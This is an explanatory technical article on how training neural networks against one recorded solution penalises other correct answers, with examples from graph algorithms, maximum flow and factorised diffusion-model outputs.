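# Training a learner on one reference solution when many solutions are correct

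## What does it mean to train on one reference when many solutions are correct?

In supervised learning, a program learns a task from examples, each of which pairs an input with an answer to imitate. This suits tasks where each input has one right answer, such as reading a handwritten digit. But a theorem can have several proofs, and many different programs can solve the same programming exercise. The training data for such tasks usually contain one answer per input, because one person wrote it or one algorithm produced it. Standard training then counts any other answer as an error, even if it is correct.

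A walker crossing from one corner of a city block to the opposite corner can go north and then east, or east and then north, and both routes are equally short. The input is the map with its two endpoints, and the *valid set*, meaning all the outputs that count as correct for that input, has two members. An input whose valid set has more than one member has *solution multiplicity*. Valid sets grow quickly with the size of the grid, from 252 equally short routes across five blocks by five to 184,756 across ten by ten. If a route planner that always prefers north supplies the training examples, each example holds only one route and the turns that led to it. This record of one run is called the *reference trace*.

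In a Sudoku with several completions, the parts of an answer depend on each other. Newspapers print puzzles with one completion, but a puzzle with too few clues can have several. Say four cells remain empty, at the corners of a rectangle that spans two rows, two columns and two boxes, and each could hold a 1 or a 2. The upper pair can be 1, 2 and the lower pair 2, 1, or the other way round, so a choice in one cell determines the other three. Combining the upper pair from one completion with the lower pair from the other breaks the rules, because a column then has two 1s. Even a Sudoku with one completion can be filled in many orders, so a recorded sequence of moves is one of many correct sequences.

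A network for this kind of task typically gives a probability to each option. The usual measure of its error is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded answer. The loss is near 0 when that probability is near 1, and it climbs steeply as the probability shrinks. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, the numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss. We can compare four networks with the walker at the first corner, where the reference trace has "north".

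| Probability of north (recorded) | Probability of east (equally short) | Probability of south (wrong way) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 3.00 |

The networks in the last two rows have the same loss, but one almost always sends the walker along a good route and the other almost always sends the walker away from the destination. The loss doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the probability of the recorded answer.

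### Networks that imitate algorithms

The problem is easiest to study where someone can work out all the correct answers, as in *neural algorithmic reasoning*, the field that trains neural networks to carry out textbook algorithms. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (Kujawa, Poole and colleagues, 2024) uses traffic directions to explain why a network should learn what a short program already does perfectly. A shortest-path algorithm needs one number per street, so somebody has to combine distance and congestion into that number, and a bad number gives bad directions however good the algorithm is. A network can take in the raw data, but networks tend to fail on inputs larger than those they trained on, while algorithms remain reliable. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021), Petar Veličković and Charles Blundell proposed combining the two by training a network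 to imitate the individual steps of an algorithm on abstract inputs, then replacing the parts that read inputs and write outputs with parts that handle natural data.

The inputs are graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges connecting some of them. The standard design is called encode-process-decode. An encoder turns the features of each node and edge into a list of numbers, a processor updates these lists, and a decoder turns the result into predictions. The processor is usually a graph neural network, in which each node revises its numbers using messages computed from its neighbours' numbers. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Gleb Rodionov and Liudmila Prokhorenkova, 2024) describes running the processor repeatedly, for instance once for each step of the original algorithm, so that it mimics the execution in its hidden numbers.

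What the network has to predict along the way are *hints*, the intermediate states of the algorithm. Depth-first search, a method of visiting every node in a graph, is a good example. It follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up to the last node with an unvisited neighbour and continues from there. A program that runs it keeps a colour for each node (white for unvisited, gray for discovered, black for finished) and notes the times at which it discovered and finished the node. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, write out the usual training target. At step *t* the network receives the problem and the current state, and it must predict the state at step *t* + 1. The loss for that step is a sum over the kinds of hint:

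loss at step *t* = Σᵢ ℓ(predicted hint *i* at *t* + 1, recorded hint *i* at *t* + 1)

The loss ℓ is cross-entropy for categories such as colour and squared error for numbers such as discovery times. Training lowers the total loss over all steps and examples. Depth-first search permits a network to visit a different neighbour first than the reference does, but doing so increases the loss on every hint the choice affects, for as long as the two traversals differ.

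### Where the single reference comes from

Most work in the field uses one collection of such traces, which Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022). They chose 30 algorithms from 94 candidates in *Introduction to Algorithms*, the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein whose initials give the benchmark its name. They excluded, among others, algorithms that output a number, such as maximum flow. They then ran each algorithm on random inputs and recorded its steps. The original release has 1,000 training traces per algorithm on inputs of 16 nodes. Its tests use 64 nodes, to check whether a network has learned the procedure or only patterns specific to small graphs.

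Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm is only "*one* way of attacking a problem". Insertion sort and quicksort return the same sorted list, so choosing between them changes only the hints, which record the algorithm's intermediate steps. In other tasks, the answer itself depends on which of several equally good nodes the algorithm picks. The benchmark gives every node a position number between 0 and 1, and its *tie-breaking rule* is to pick the node with the smallest number.

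The effect appears even in a graph of three nodes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with each connected to the other two. Suppose a depth-first search starts at node 0. The benchmark stores the result as a list of each node's parent, which is the node from which the search reached it. The start node counts as its own parent. The search can go from 0 to 1 to 2, which gives [0, 0, 1], or from 0 to 2 to 1, which gives [0, 2, 0]. Both are correct depth-first searches, but the tie-breaking rule picks node 1 over node 2, so [0, 0, 1] becomes the target and [0, 2, 0] counts as an error.

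In the benchmark's defence, the network receives the position numbers as input, so it can work out which answer the rule selects. Read literally, the task of imitating this algorithm with this rule has one solution. The underlying problem of finding some depth-first tree has many solutions, so the network has to learn an arbitrary convention as well as the method.

How much the convention matters depends on the task. The benchmark draws edge weights, such as the lengths of streets, from a continuous range, so two different paths almost never have the same total weight. The shortest path is therefore almost always unique, and Kujawa and colleagues had to restrict the weights to 1, 2 and 3 to get enough ties to study. Breadth-first search visits all nodes one edge away from the start, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. It ignores weights, as does depth-first search, so ties are common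 in both.

Training also pulls the network back to the recorded trace. In the original experiments, Veličković and colleagues fed the network the true hints at each training step with probability one half, and otherwise let it continue from its own predictions. The target was the same in both cases, so a network that had gone to node 2 first and continued from there would still be trained toward a target computed for a search that had gone to node 1.

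### Three kinds of training signal

All of this is *fixed-trace supervision*: training that penalises every departure from the reference trace, valid or not. There are two broad alternatives.

In *flexible supervision*, the target can be any valid solution, or a distribution over the valid solutions or the valid next steps. Kujawa and colleagues, for instance, run the algorithm 20 times with random tie-breaking and train the network on how often each node is the parent of each other node. In the three-node graph, node 1's parent is node 0 in about half the runs and node 2 in the rest, so the target includes both.

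*Outcome-based supervision* uses only the final result and sets no targets for the steps that led to it. For example, *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) treats the algorithm's steps as moves in a game and, in some experiments, gives the network a reward of 1 if it ends with a correct solution.

Training can leave out the intermediate steps and still rely on a single reference. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023), a version of the benchmark for much larger graphs, trained each of its networks both with hints and without. The networks without hints had no intermediate states to match, but their final target for depth-first search was still one particular tree, so training would have penalized a network that answered [0, 2, 0] in the three-node example. Rewarding any correct final tree is also outcome-based supervision, but it behaves quite differently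 because it uses a *validity check*, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct without comparing it with a reference. It therefore helps to ask which parts of the work a training method grades, and whether it grades them against one answer or against the rules of the problem.

### Scoring has the same problem

Researchers usually test a network against the same kind of reference they trained it on. The common score is *node accuracy*, the share of labels (here, each node's parent) that match the reference. Published averages over the benchmark's 30 tasks have risen from about 51% for the best of the original baselines to 88.41% for Huang and colleagues. *Graph accuracy* is a stricter score, the share of graphs in which every label matches.

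A network can label most nodes correctly and still get very few whole graphs right. Suppose it gets each node right with probability 0.92, and errors at different nodes are independent. The chance that all 64 labels in a test graph are right is 0.92⁶⁴, or about 0.5%. To get half of the graphs entirely right, the network would need a node accuracy of 98.9%. This matters because one wrong parent can cut a whole branch off from the source and ruin every path that runs through it. Minder and colleagues tested networks on breadth-first search in random graphs of 1,600 nodes. The networks had node accuracies of 98% to 99% but got almost no graph completely right.

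Treating errors as independent works fairly well as an approximation, though real errors are not exactly independent. Kujawa and colleagues measured a node accuracy of 98% for the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm on graphs of 64 nodes. If the errors were independent, graph accuracy would be about 27%. The measured value was 21%, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

Neither score accounts for multiple correct answers, and node accuracy can even rank a wrong answer above a correct one. In the three-node example with reference [0, 0, 1], the other correct tree, [0, 2, 0], matches the reference in one place out of three and scores 33%. The list [0, 0, 0], which makes nodes 1 and 2 children of node 0, matches in two places and scores 67%. But no depth-first search can produce [0, 0, 0], because after reaching node 1 the search must go on to node 2 before it backs up.

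Giving credit for each label that appears in *some* correct answer does not fix the problem, as Kujawa and colleagues explain. In the same example, node 0 is the parent of node 1 in one correct tree and the parent of node 2 in the other, so [0, 0, 0] would score 100% despite matching neither tree. As with the Sudoku, the labels have to fit each other, and scoring them one at a time does not check whether they do.

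That leaves checking whether the whole output is valid, which is simple for some tasks. A breadth-first tree is correct if it starts at the right node and puts every other node at its true distance from the start. For shortest paths, a checker follows the parents back to the source, confirms that the edges exist, and compares the path's total weight with the true minimum, which is the same number even when several paths achieve it. Depth-first search is harder to check. Kujawa and colleagues knew of no existing method, so they wrote their own. It uses the fact that a depth-first search, once it enters a node, visits every unvisited node it can reach from there before it backtracks. The checker retraces the proposed tree node by node and rejects it if no possible next move fits.

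Schutz and colleagues scored the same networks both ways. They trained a standard design on the benchmark's fixed traces, five times over, and tested it on 100 graphs of 64 nodes. They counted an answer as correct if the algorithm could have produced it under any ordering of the nodes. (They keep the word "valid" for something weaker, such as a salesman's tour that visits every city once but may be far too long.)

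| Task | Graphs that match the reference | Graphs with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 87.4% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Bellman-Ford (shortest paths) | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Prim (cheapest tree connecting all nodes) | 2.6% | 2.6% |

In breadth-first search, about one graph in eight had counted as a failure even though every one of those trees was correct. The depth-first result needs more caution. Its standard deviation across training runs was 28.6 points, and the check accepted a search from any starting node, so tie-breaking may not account for all of the difference. Still, graph accuracy against one reference is only a lower bound on correctness, and the gap depends on how many other correct answers there are. For Bellman-Ford and Prim, random weights leave one correct answer per graph, so the two columns are identical and the low scores are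 real failures.

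## Why was a network learning maximum flow penalised for choosing correct paths?

The maximum flow problem is to find how much a network of pipes, roads or cables can carry from one point to another. In *Neural Bipartite Matching*, Georgiev and Liò (2020) trained a graph neural network to solve it by imitating a textbook algorithm. Their first attempt failed, which they attributed to the training targets. The algorithm often has several correct paths to choose from, but the loss went up whenever the model chose one other than the path in the recorded run.

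### How the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm works

The input is a directed graph with a source *s*, a sink *t* and a capacity *c*(*u*, *v*) for each edge, which is the most that edge can carry. A flow assigns an amount *f*(*u*, *v*) to each edge. It has to obey two rules, which appear in this form in Polak and Zub (2022), *Learning-Augmented Maximum Flow*:

- Capacity: *f*(*u*, *v*) ≤ *c*(*u*, *v*) for every edge.
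- Conservation: for every node except *s* and *t*, the total flow in equals the total flow out.

The value of a flow is the total amount leaving *s*, and the task is to make it as large as possible.

The Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which dates from 1956, builds up the flow one path at a time. It keeps track of the residual capacity of each connection, which is how much more the algorithm could still send from *u* to *v*:

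residual capacity = *c*(*u*, *v*) − *f*(*u*, *v*) + *f*(*v*, *u*)

The last term is there because the algorithm can cancel flow that already runs the other way. The steps are:

1. Start with no flow.
2. Find an *augmenting path*, a route from *s* to *t* on which every edge has residual capacity above zero.
3. Find the bottleneck, the smallest residual capacity on that path.
4. Send that amount along the path. This lowers the residual capacity of each edge on it and raises the residual capacity in the reverse direction by the same amount.
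5. Repeat from step 2 until no augmenting path is left.

Step 2 can use any augmenting path because the reverse capacities let the algorithm undo earlier choices. Suppose *s* leads to *a* and *b*, both lead to *t*, another edge runs from *a* to *b*, and every capacity is 1. If the algorithm first chooses *s*-*a*-*b*-*t*, it fills *s*-*a* and *b*-*t*, leaving no route with spare capacity along the original edges. But it can cancel the flow from *a* to *b*, so *s*-*b*-*a*-*t* is an augmenting path. Using that path leaves one unit on *s*-*a*-*t* and one on *s*-*b*-*t*, which is the maximum. With whole-number capacities, the algorithm ends at a maximum flow whichever augmenting paths it chooses. The choices affect only the number of steps and, if there are several maximum flows, which one it reaches.

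### Two penalties in a four-node network

Without the edge from *a* to *b*, the graph has four edges of capacity 1 (*s*-*a*, *a*-*t*, *s*-*b* and *b*-*t*) and two augmenting paths, *s*-*a*-*t* and *s*-*b*-*t*. The algorithm must use both paths, and the final flow is the same in either order. Suppose the recorded run starts with *s*-*a*-*t*.

A network usually describes a path by giving each node's predecessor, the node just before it, so in the first step the target for *t* is *a*. A network that gives *b* a probability of 0.9 and *a* a probability of 0.1 has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. An undecided network, with 0.5 on each, has a loss of 0.69. A network that puts 0.9 on *s*, which has no edge to *t*, and 0.1 on *a* also has a loss of 2.30, so choosing *b*, which is correct, is penalised as much as choosing an impossible predecessor.

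As in the depth-first search example, the network is penalised again if it continues from its own choice while the targets still come from the recorded run.

| | Recorded run | Network that began with *s*-*b*-*t* |
|---|---|---|
| First path used | *s*-*a*-*t* | *s*-*b*-*t* |
| Path with capacity left | *s*-*b*-*t* | *s*-*a*-*t* |
| Target for the second step | *s*-*b*-*t* | *s*-*b*-*t* |

In the right-hand column, the network has already filled *s*-*b*-*t*, so the target path can carry no more flow. If the network correctly assigns a probability of 0.9 to *a* as the predecessor of *t*, and 0.1 to *b*, its loss is again 2.30. If it assigns 0.9 to *b*, its loss is only 0.11, but the flow stays at 1 instead of reaching 2. The penalty now trains the network to make a mistake, whereas in the first case it favoured one correct answer over another.

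Trainers can avoid the second penalty by giving the network the recorded state at every step. But no recorded states are available when the network is solving a new problem, so it has to work from states that may never have appeared in training.

### Making the recorded path predictable

Georgiev and Liò applied the algorithm to bipartite matching. A bipartite graph has two groups of nodes, such as workers and jobs, and its edges run only between the groups. The task is to form as many worker-job pairs as possible, using each worker and each job at most once. This becomes a flow problem if we connect the source to every worker, connect every job to the sink, and give each edge a capacity of 1. Each unit of flow then stands for one pair.

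The researchers first took the target paths from breadth-first or depth-first search, but found the network too difficult to train this way. The search and the network could choose different valid paths, they write, "but the learner is 'penalised' for its decision".

Georgiev and Liò solved this by attaching an extra weight to each edge, giving the weights to the neural network as input, and asking for the augmenting path with the smallest total weight. If the weights in the four-node network are 2 on *s*-*a*, 3 on *a*-*t*, 6 on *s*-*b* and 1 on *b*-*t*, the path totals are 5 and 7, so the target is *s*-*a*-*t*. If the two paths' weights were swapped, the target would be *s*-*b*-*t*. Two paths can still tie for the smallest total, but they report that this rarely happened.

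The weights help because they make the input determine the target, even though they have nothing to do with maximum flow. Without them, *a* and *b* are indistinguishable, since each has one edge from the source and one to the sink, all of capacity 1. A graph neural network therefore has to give them the same probability unless some other input separates them. It can give each at most 0.5, so its loss can't fall below 0.69. Georgiev and Liò describe capacities and weights as inputs, but not node numbers. If their first attempt also had no node numbers, the same limit applied wherever the graph was symmetric.

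This is still fixed-trace supervision. A network that returns the second-lightest path is still penalised, even though that path would work just as well. The network also has to learn to find lightest paths, which the original problem never required, but it now has a target it can predict.

The same concern affected how Georgiev and Liò trained the rest of the algorithm. In a matching problem every capacity is 1, so every edge on an augmenting path is a bottleneck and step 3 has no single right answer. They therefore trained the bottleneck and update steps on separate random walks of length 5, with whole-number capacities from 1 to 10, to give what they call a "unique supervision signal". The signal was probably not always unique. If the five capacities are independent and all values are equally likely, about 23% of such walks have a tie for the smallest capacity.

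### How well the weighted version worked

The training set had 300 bipartite graphs with 8 nodes on each side, and the validation set had 50 more. The tests used 50 graphs at each of four sizes, up to 64 nodes on each side. Georgiev and Liò simulated the whole algorithm with the network's outputs and checked whether the final flow had the maximum value, rather than scoring each step against a recorded run. Any maximum matching therefore counted as correct, whichever paths led to it.

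The simulation also needed a way to decide when to stop, because when the network returns an unusable path, it may have made a mistake or there may be no paths left. One version stopped after a set number of failed attempts in a row. The other trained the network on breadth-first search to predict whether the sink was still reachable. This training doesn't penalise correct answers, because whether a node is reachable doesn't depend on the route the search takes.

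| Network and stopping rule | 8 per side | 16 per side | 32 per side | 64 per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing, 1 failed attempt | 97% | 90% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Message passing, 3 failed attempts | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Message passing, 5 failed attempts | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Message passing, predicted reachability | 99.8% | 95.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Principal neighbourhood aggregation, predicted reachability | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

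(Principal neighbourhood aggregation is a design in which each node combines its neighbours' messages in several ways at once.)

Allowing more attempts helped because the simulation drew new random weights each time. If several augmenting paths exist, new weights can make a different one the lightest, and the network may find that one more easily. Having several correct paths therefore gave the network more chances to succeed, although it had made training harder.

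The perfect scores on the largest graphs are less impressive than they look, because those graphs had more edges per node. Each possible edge was present with probability 1/4, so a node had about 2 edges on average in the smallest graphs and 16 in the largest. More edges leave more ways to complete a matching, and in a separate test Georgiev and Liò found that denser graphs were easier for both designs. The averages come from 10 simulation runs, so they don't show how much retraining the networks would change the results.

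The network in the last row needed 200 extra training graphs for the reachability task as well as predictable path targets. Without the extra graphs, it scored 100% and 99.4% at the two smaller sizes but 0% at the two larger ones.

Georgiev and Liò give no figures for the version that failed, so the table doesn't show how much harm the ambiguous targets did. Their explanation is plausible, but they changed the algorithm at the same time as they made the target predictable. They replaced breadth-first and depth-first search with Bellman-Ford, which finds lightest paths through repeated local updates, much as a graph neural network passes messages. Some of the improvement may have come from the change of algorithm. A fair comparison would have trained the same network on Bellman-Ford paths with the weights hidden from it.

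In *Algorithm-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Leakage Detection and Localization*, Zhang and Fink (2024) adopt the method without filling this gap. They wanted to use a network that had learned about flow to help find leaks in water pipes. They describe the same difficulty with breadth-first and depth-first search and follow Georgiev and Liò in using random weights and Bellman-Ford, partly because graph neural networks suit that algorithm. They also number the nodes, as the CLRS benchmark does, to settle any remaining ties.

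### From matchings to general networks

*Dual Algorithmic Reasoning* (Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković, 2023) extended the approach to general graphs with varied capacities. One part of the network imitates Bellman-Ford to find the lightest augmenting path, and another updates the flow. The input again includes the extra weights, which are between 0 and 1. These weights also determine which maximum flow the recorded run ends with, which matters because the network has to predict the flow on every edge.

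Their main addition was a second target, the minimum cut. A cut divides the nodes into a group containing *s* and a group containing *t*, and its capacity is the total capacity of the edges from the first group to the second. The minimum cut has the smallest capacity, which always equals the maximum flow. Numeroso explains why this target should help in his doctoral dissertation, *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024). To find a maximum flow, a neural network has to identify the edges that limit it, and the input doesn't mark them. Errors also accumulate, because each step starts from the flow the previous step produced.

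A graph can have several minimum cuts. The four-node network has four, since *a* and *b* can each go on either side. But the usual way to pick one is to take all the nodes that *s* can still reach when the algorithm finishes. This gives the same cut for every maximum flow, so the labels don't depend on which paths the recorded run chose.

Numeroso and colleagues trained on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes and tested on graphs of 64. On graphs like those in training, the best design had an average error in flow per edge of 0.314 when it predicted the flow directly, 0.266 when it imitated Ford-Fulkerson, and 0.234 when it also learned the minimum cut. Random guesses had an error of 0.740.

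The minimum cut made a much bigger difference to the total flow, where the average error fell from 7.86 to 0.34. This error is zero for any flow with the right total, whereas the edge score compares the prediction with a single recorded flow and would count a different maximum flow as wrong. However, the error in the total covers only the flow leaving *s* and entering *t*, so it misses flow that appears or disappears in between. The networks did break the conservation rule, and Numeroso and colleagues wrote a separate procedure to repair the networks' outputs.

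All the networks that imitated Ford-Fulkerson received the weights, so these results don't measure what the weights contributed. A predictable path was far from sufficient, since the network with an error of 7.86 had one too. The second penalty from the four-node example could still occur. Training began with recorded states but mostly used the network's own predictions, so a network that took a different path could face targets that no longer fitted its situation.

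### Letting the exact algorithm finish the job

Other work uses a learned prediction to help the exact algorithm instead of replacing it. Polak and Zub start Ford-Fulkerson from a predicted flow, reduce it wherever it exceeds a capacity, and then add augmenting paths until none is left. The result is always a maximum flow, so the quality of the prediction affects only the running time, which is at most proportional to the number of edges times the prediction's error. The error is the sum of the differences between predicted and optimal flow over all edges.

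Polak and Zub point out that this bound holds for every maximum flow at once, so a prediction is good if it is close to any of them. Davies, Moseley and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Flows for Faster Ford-Fulkerson*, build this into their definition of the error:

error = the smallest distance from the predicted flow to any maximum flow

Suppose *s* leads to *a* and *b*, both lead to *c*, and *c* leads to *t*, all with capacity 1. The maximum flow is 1, and it can go through *a* or *b*. If the recorded solution uses *a* and the prediction uses *b*, they differ by 1 on each of four edges, so the distance between them is 4. Davies and colleagues define the error so that it is 0 in this case, and the algorithm needs no further steps. Their method also accepts predictions that break the conservation rule, and its worst-case running time is asymptotically no worse than that of ordinary Ford-Fulkerson.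 On image segmentation, where a maximum flow separates an object from its background, it ran 2 to 5 times faster in sequences of related photographs.

The single reference solution appears again in work on learning the prediction. Polak and Zub compute one maximum flow for each training example and look for the prediction with the smallest average distance to those flows. Davies and colleagues prove that good predictions are learnable, but only under an added assumption that the optimal flows are unique.

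Wiesler and Baxley (2026), in *Graph Neural Network-Informed Predictive Flows for Faster Ford-Fulkerson and PAC-Learnability*, propose to guide the choice of path with a graph neural network that scores every edge once, at the start. The algorithm then repeatedly takes the edge with the highest score and looks for a path from source to sink through that edge. If it stops only when no augmenting path is left, the flow is a maximum however bad the scores are. The published pseudocode needs a correction, though, because if no path runs through the top edge, that edge keeps its place and the algorithm selects it again forever. Wiesler and Baxley claim in the abstract that their method needs significantly fewer augmentations, but they report no experiments and leave the running-time proof to future work.

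There are measurements for a close relative of the problem. Yavlovich, Agbaria and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts*, study how to assign *N* workers to *N* jobs at the lowest total cost. The exact solver they use keeps a number *uᵢ* for each worker and *vⱼ* for each job, such that *uᵢ* + *vⱼ* never exceeds the cost of giving job *j* to worker *i*. Their network predicts the workers' numbers, and a simple formula then sets each job's number as high as the rule allows:

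*vⱼ* = the minimum over all workers *i* of (cost*ᵢⱼ* − *uᵢ*)

Any prediction therefore gives the solver a legal starting point, from which it uses augmenting paths to reach the optimum. The solver could match about 76% of the workers immediately, compared with about 26% from its standard start, and it needed about 68% fewer searches for augmenting paths. On the largest synthetic problems, with 16,384 workers, the whole process was at least twice as fast on average as the standard solvers. Every solution in the tests was optimal.

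Even here, the network is trained on one reference solution when many would work. Adding 5 to every worker's number and subtracting 5 from every job's number leaves every worker-job sum unchanged, so the shifted numbers are just as useful to the solver. But the main part of the loss is the average distance from the exact solver's numbers, so it would count the shifted prediction as off by 5 for every worker. If this makes the network's predictions worse, the solver takes longer but still returns an optimal assignment.

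## What does the loss push a learner toward when several answers are correct?

Georgiev and Liò had trouble training a network on arbitrary path choices until they made the input determine the path. This is possibly because training moves a network toward the predictions with the lowest average loss, and those predictions depend on how someone picked the reference from the valid solutions.

For a given input, let *q*(*y*) be the share of references that give the answer *y*, and let *p*(*y*) be the network's probability for it. With unlimited data, the average cross-entropy loss splits into two terms:

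average loss = −Σ *q*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*) = *H*(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The entropy *H*(*q*) = −Σ *q*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*) measures how unpredictable the references are, and the network can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(*q* ‖ *p*) is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the network produces each answer as often as it occurs among the references. The formula does not depend on which answers are valid.

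Training sets rarely contain the same input twice, but the result still matters because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. In effect, it averages over the references for all the inputs it doesn't distinguish.

### A visible rule, a hidden rule and no rule

At the walker's first corner, north and east are equally good. If the route planner always breaks ties in favor of north, *q* puts all its probability on north and its entropy is 0. A network can learn this rule from the map, bring its loss down to 0 and always give a valid answer. A network can do the same with the CLRS benchmark's tie-breaking rule.

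Now suppose the routes come from a person who takes the shadier street, and the map doesn't show the time of day. Every recorded choice has a reason, but the network's input doesn't include it. If north was the shadier street on 70% of the walks, the best prediction is 0.7 for north and 0.3 for east, with a loss of 0.61. Training on more walks won't lower this loss, but adding the time of day to the input would, because it plays the same role as Georgiev and Liò's edge weights.

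The remaining case is a reference drawn at random from *K* valid answers. The average loss is then

average loss = −(1/*K*) Σ ln *p*(*yₖ*)

with the sum over the valid answers. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The *K* probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/*K*. It follows that the loss is at least ln *K*, and it equals ln *K* only if every valid answer gets a probability of exactly 1/*K*. For two answers the floor is 0.69. For the 252 shortest routes across five blocks by five it is 5.53, and for the 184,756 routes across ten by ten it is 12.13.

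A network that is never wrong can therefore have a higher loss than one that sometimes is. With two equally common valid answers, a network that gives each a probability of 0.45 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over invalid answers has a loss of 0.80. A network that always gives the same valid answer has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to the other answer, which appears in half of the references.

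The gradient shows how training gets to the even split. A network computes a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of option *k* is

gradient = *pₖ* − *tₖ*

where the target *tₖ* is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the rest. Training changes each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. Suppose the network gives north 0.9 and east 0.1. When the reference is north, the gradient for north is −0.1, which raises its score slightly. When the reference is east, the gradient is +0.9, which lowers the score a lot. The average is +0.4, so north loses ground until it reaches 0.5. Even there the single examples keep pushing by 0.5 in one direction or the other and cancel only on average, which adds noise to the training.

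For the walker, north and east are both correct, so a network that picks each of them half the time never makes a mistake. Mistakes start when an answer has several parts that have to fit together.

### When the parts of an answer have to agree

A model can produce an answer step by step, with each part depending on the parts before it:

*p*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = *p*(*y*₁) × *p*(*y*₂ given *y*₁)

In principle this can represent any joint distribution, meaning any assignment of probabilities to whole answers. A *factorised output* instead predicts each part from the input alone, so the probability of a two-part answer is *p*(*y*₁) × *p*(*y*₂). This is faster because the model can compute all the parts at once. Many puzzle solvers and graph networks work this way.

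*Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) gives the smallest example of the problem. An answer consists of two binary digits, and the valid answers are (0, 1) and (1, 0). If both occur equally often as references, each digit is 0 half the time, so the loss for each digit is lowest at a probability of 0.5. The model then produces all four pairs equally often, and half of its samples are invalid. Picking the more probable value for each digit instead of sampling doesn't help, because 0 and 1 are equally probable.

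A factorised model could avoid most of these errors by leaning toward one of the answers, but the loss works against it:

| Model | Average loss | Valid samples |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised, 0.5 for each digit | 1.39 | 50% |
| Factorised, 0.9 for each digit of (0, 1) | 2.41 | 82% |
| Factorised, 0.99 for each digit of (0, 1) | 4.62 | 98% |
| Joint, 0.5 for each whole answer | 0.69 | 100% |

Among the factorised models, the one with the lowest loss gives the most invalid answers. *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* (2022) describes the same pattern for sentences. A model that gets the frequency of every word right has a lower loss but mixes words from two sentences, while a model with a higher loss produces only one of the sentences and gets the word combinations right.

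The damage grows quickly with the distance between the solutions. Suppose two equally common solutions differ in *r* binary positions and agree everywhere else. The model gives 0.5 to each value in those positions, so it hits a particular solution with probability (1/2)^*r*. There are two to hit:

probability of a valid sample = 2 × (1/2)^*r* = 2^(1−*r*)

For *r* = 10 this is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%. The ambiguous Sudoku from the first section has four open cells (*r* = 4), so only one sample in eight would obey the rules.

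Li, Chen and Koltun (2018), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Networks and Guided Tree Search*, trained a network to mark the largest possible set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them. They give the example of a four-node graph with two best solutions that disagree at every node, where a network may learn to give each node a probability of 0.5. They report that sets built directly from such probabilities were generally invalid.

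### How much a factorised model has to lose

*On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* also gives the general result. However good its training, a factorised model's divergence from the data is at least the total correlation:

*C* = Σ *H*(*yᵢ*) − *H*(*y*)

*C* is the sum of the entropies of the separate parts minus the entropy of the whole answer. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits a factorised model's divergence into exactly *C* plus the errors in the separate positions, so a model that gets each position right individually still has a divergence of *C*. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that a bigger network doesn't help, because the limit comes from the form of the output.

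With two solutions that differ in *r* positions, *C* is *r* ln 2 − ln 2, so *e*^(−*C*) is 2^(1−*r*), as above. The number of valid answers is a poor predictor of how much a factorised model loses. If the only rule for ten binary digits is that the number of 1s must be even, there are 512 valid answers and the loss floor is 6.24, but *C* is only 0.69 and half of all independent samples are valid. If there are only two solutions and they differ in all ten digits, the floor is 0.69, but almost no independent sample is valid. If every combination of digits is valid, *C* is 0 and a factorised model loses nothing.

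*Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a simulation with a parity rule of this kind. The sampler had the exact probabilities for every position, so learning error played no part. When the data had little noise, sampling each position independently still broke the rule in close to 50% of blocks. Sampling each block from its joint distribution reproduced the true distribution exactly.

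*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) checked the theory on a trained language model. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and can fill in several at once, choosing each independently of the others filled in the same step. In one task, the model copies a list but replaces the item at a stated position with F. In another, it can replace any one item with F. The second task is harder for a factorised model because it has several correct answers, while the first has only one.

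When any one of *n* items may be replaced, the correct probability of keeping a given item is (*n* − 1)/*n*. If the model samples all positions at once, it makes exactly one replacement with probability ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^(*n*−1), which approaches 1/*e*, or 37%, as the list gets longer. If it takes the most probable value at each position instead, it keeps every item, so the answer is always wrong. The model's confidence does not reveal this error, since in a list of ten it is rightly 90% sure about each position.

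When the model fills two positions at a time with the most probable values, it leaves every value unchanged until two blanks remain. Exactly one of those two has to change, as in Nandwani and colleagues' example, and the model succeeds half the time. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a diffusion language model, on these tasks and measured accuracies that agreed with the predictions.

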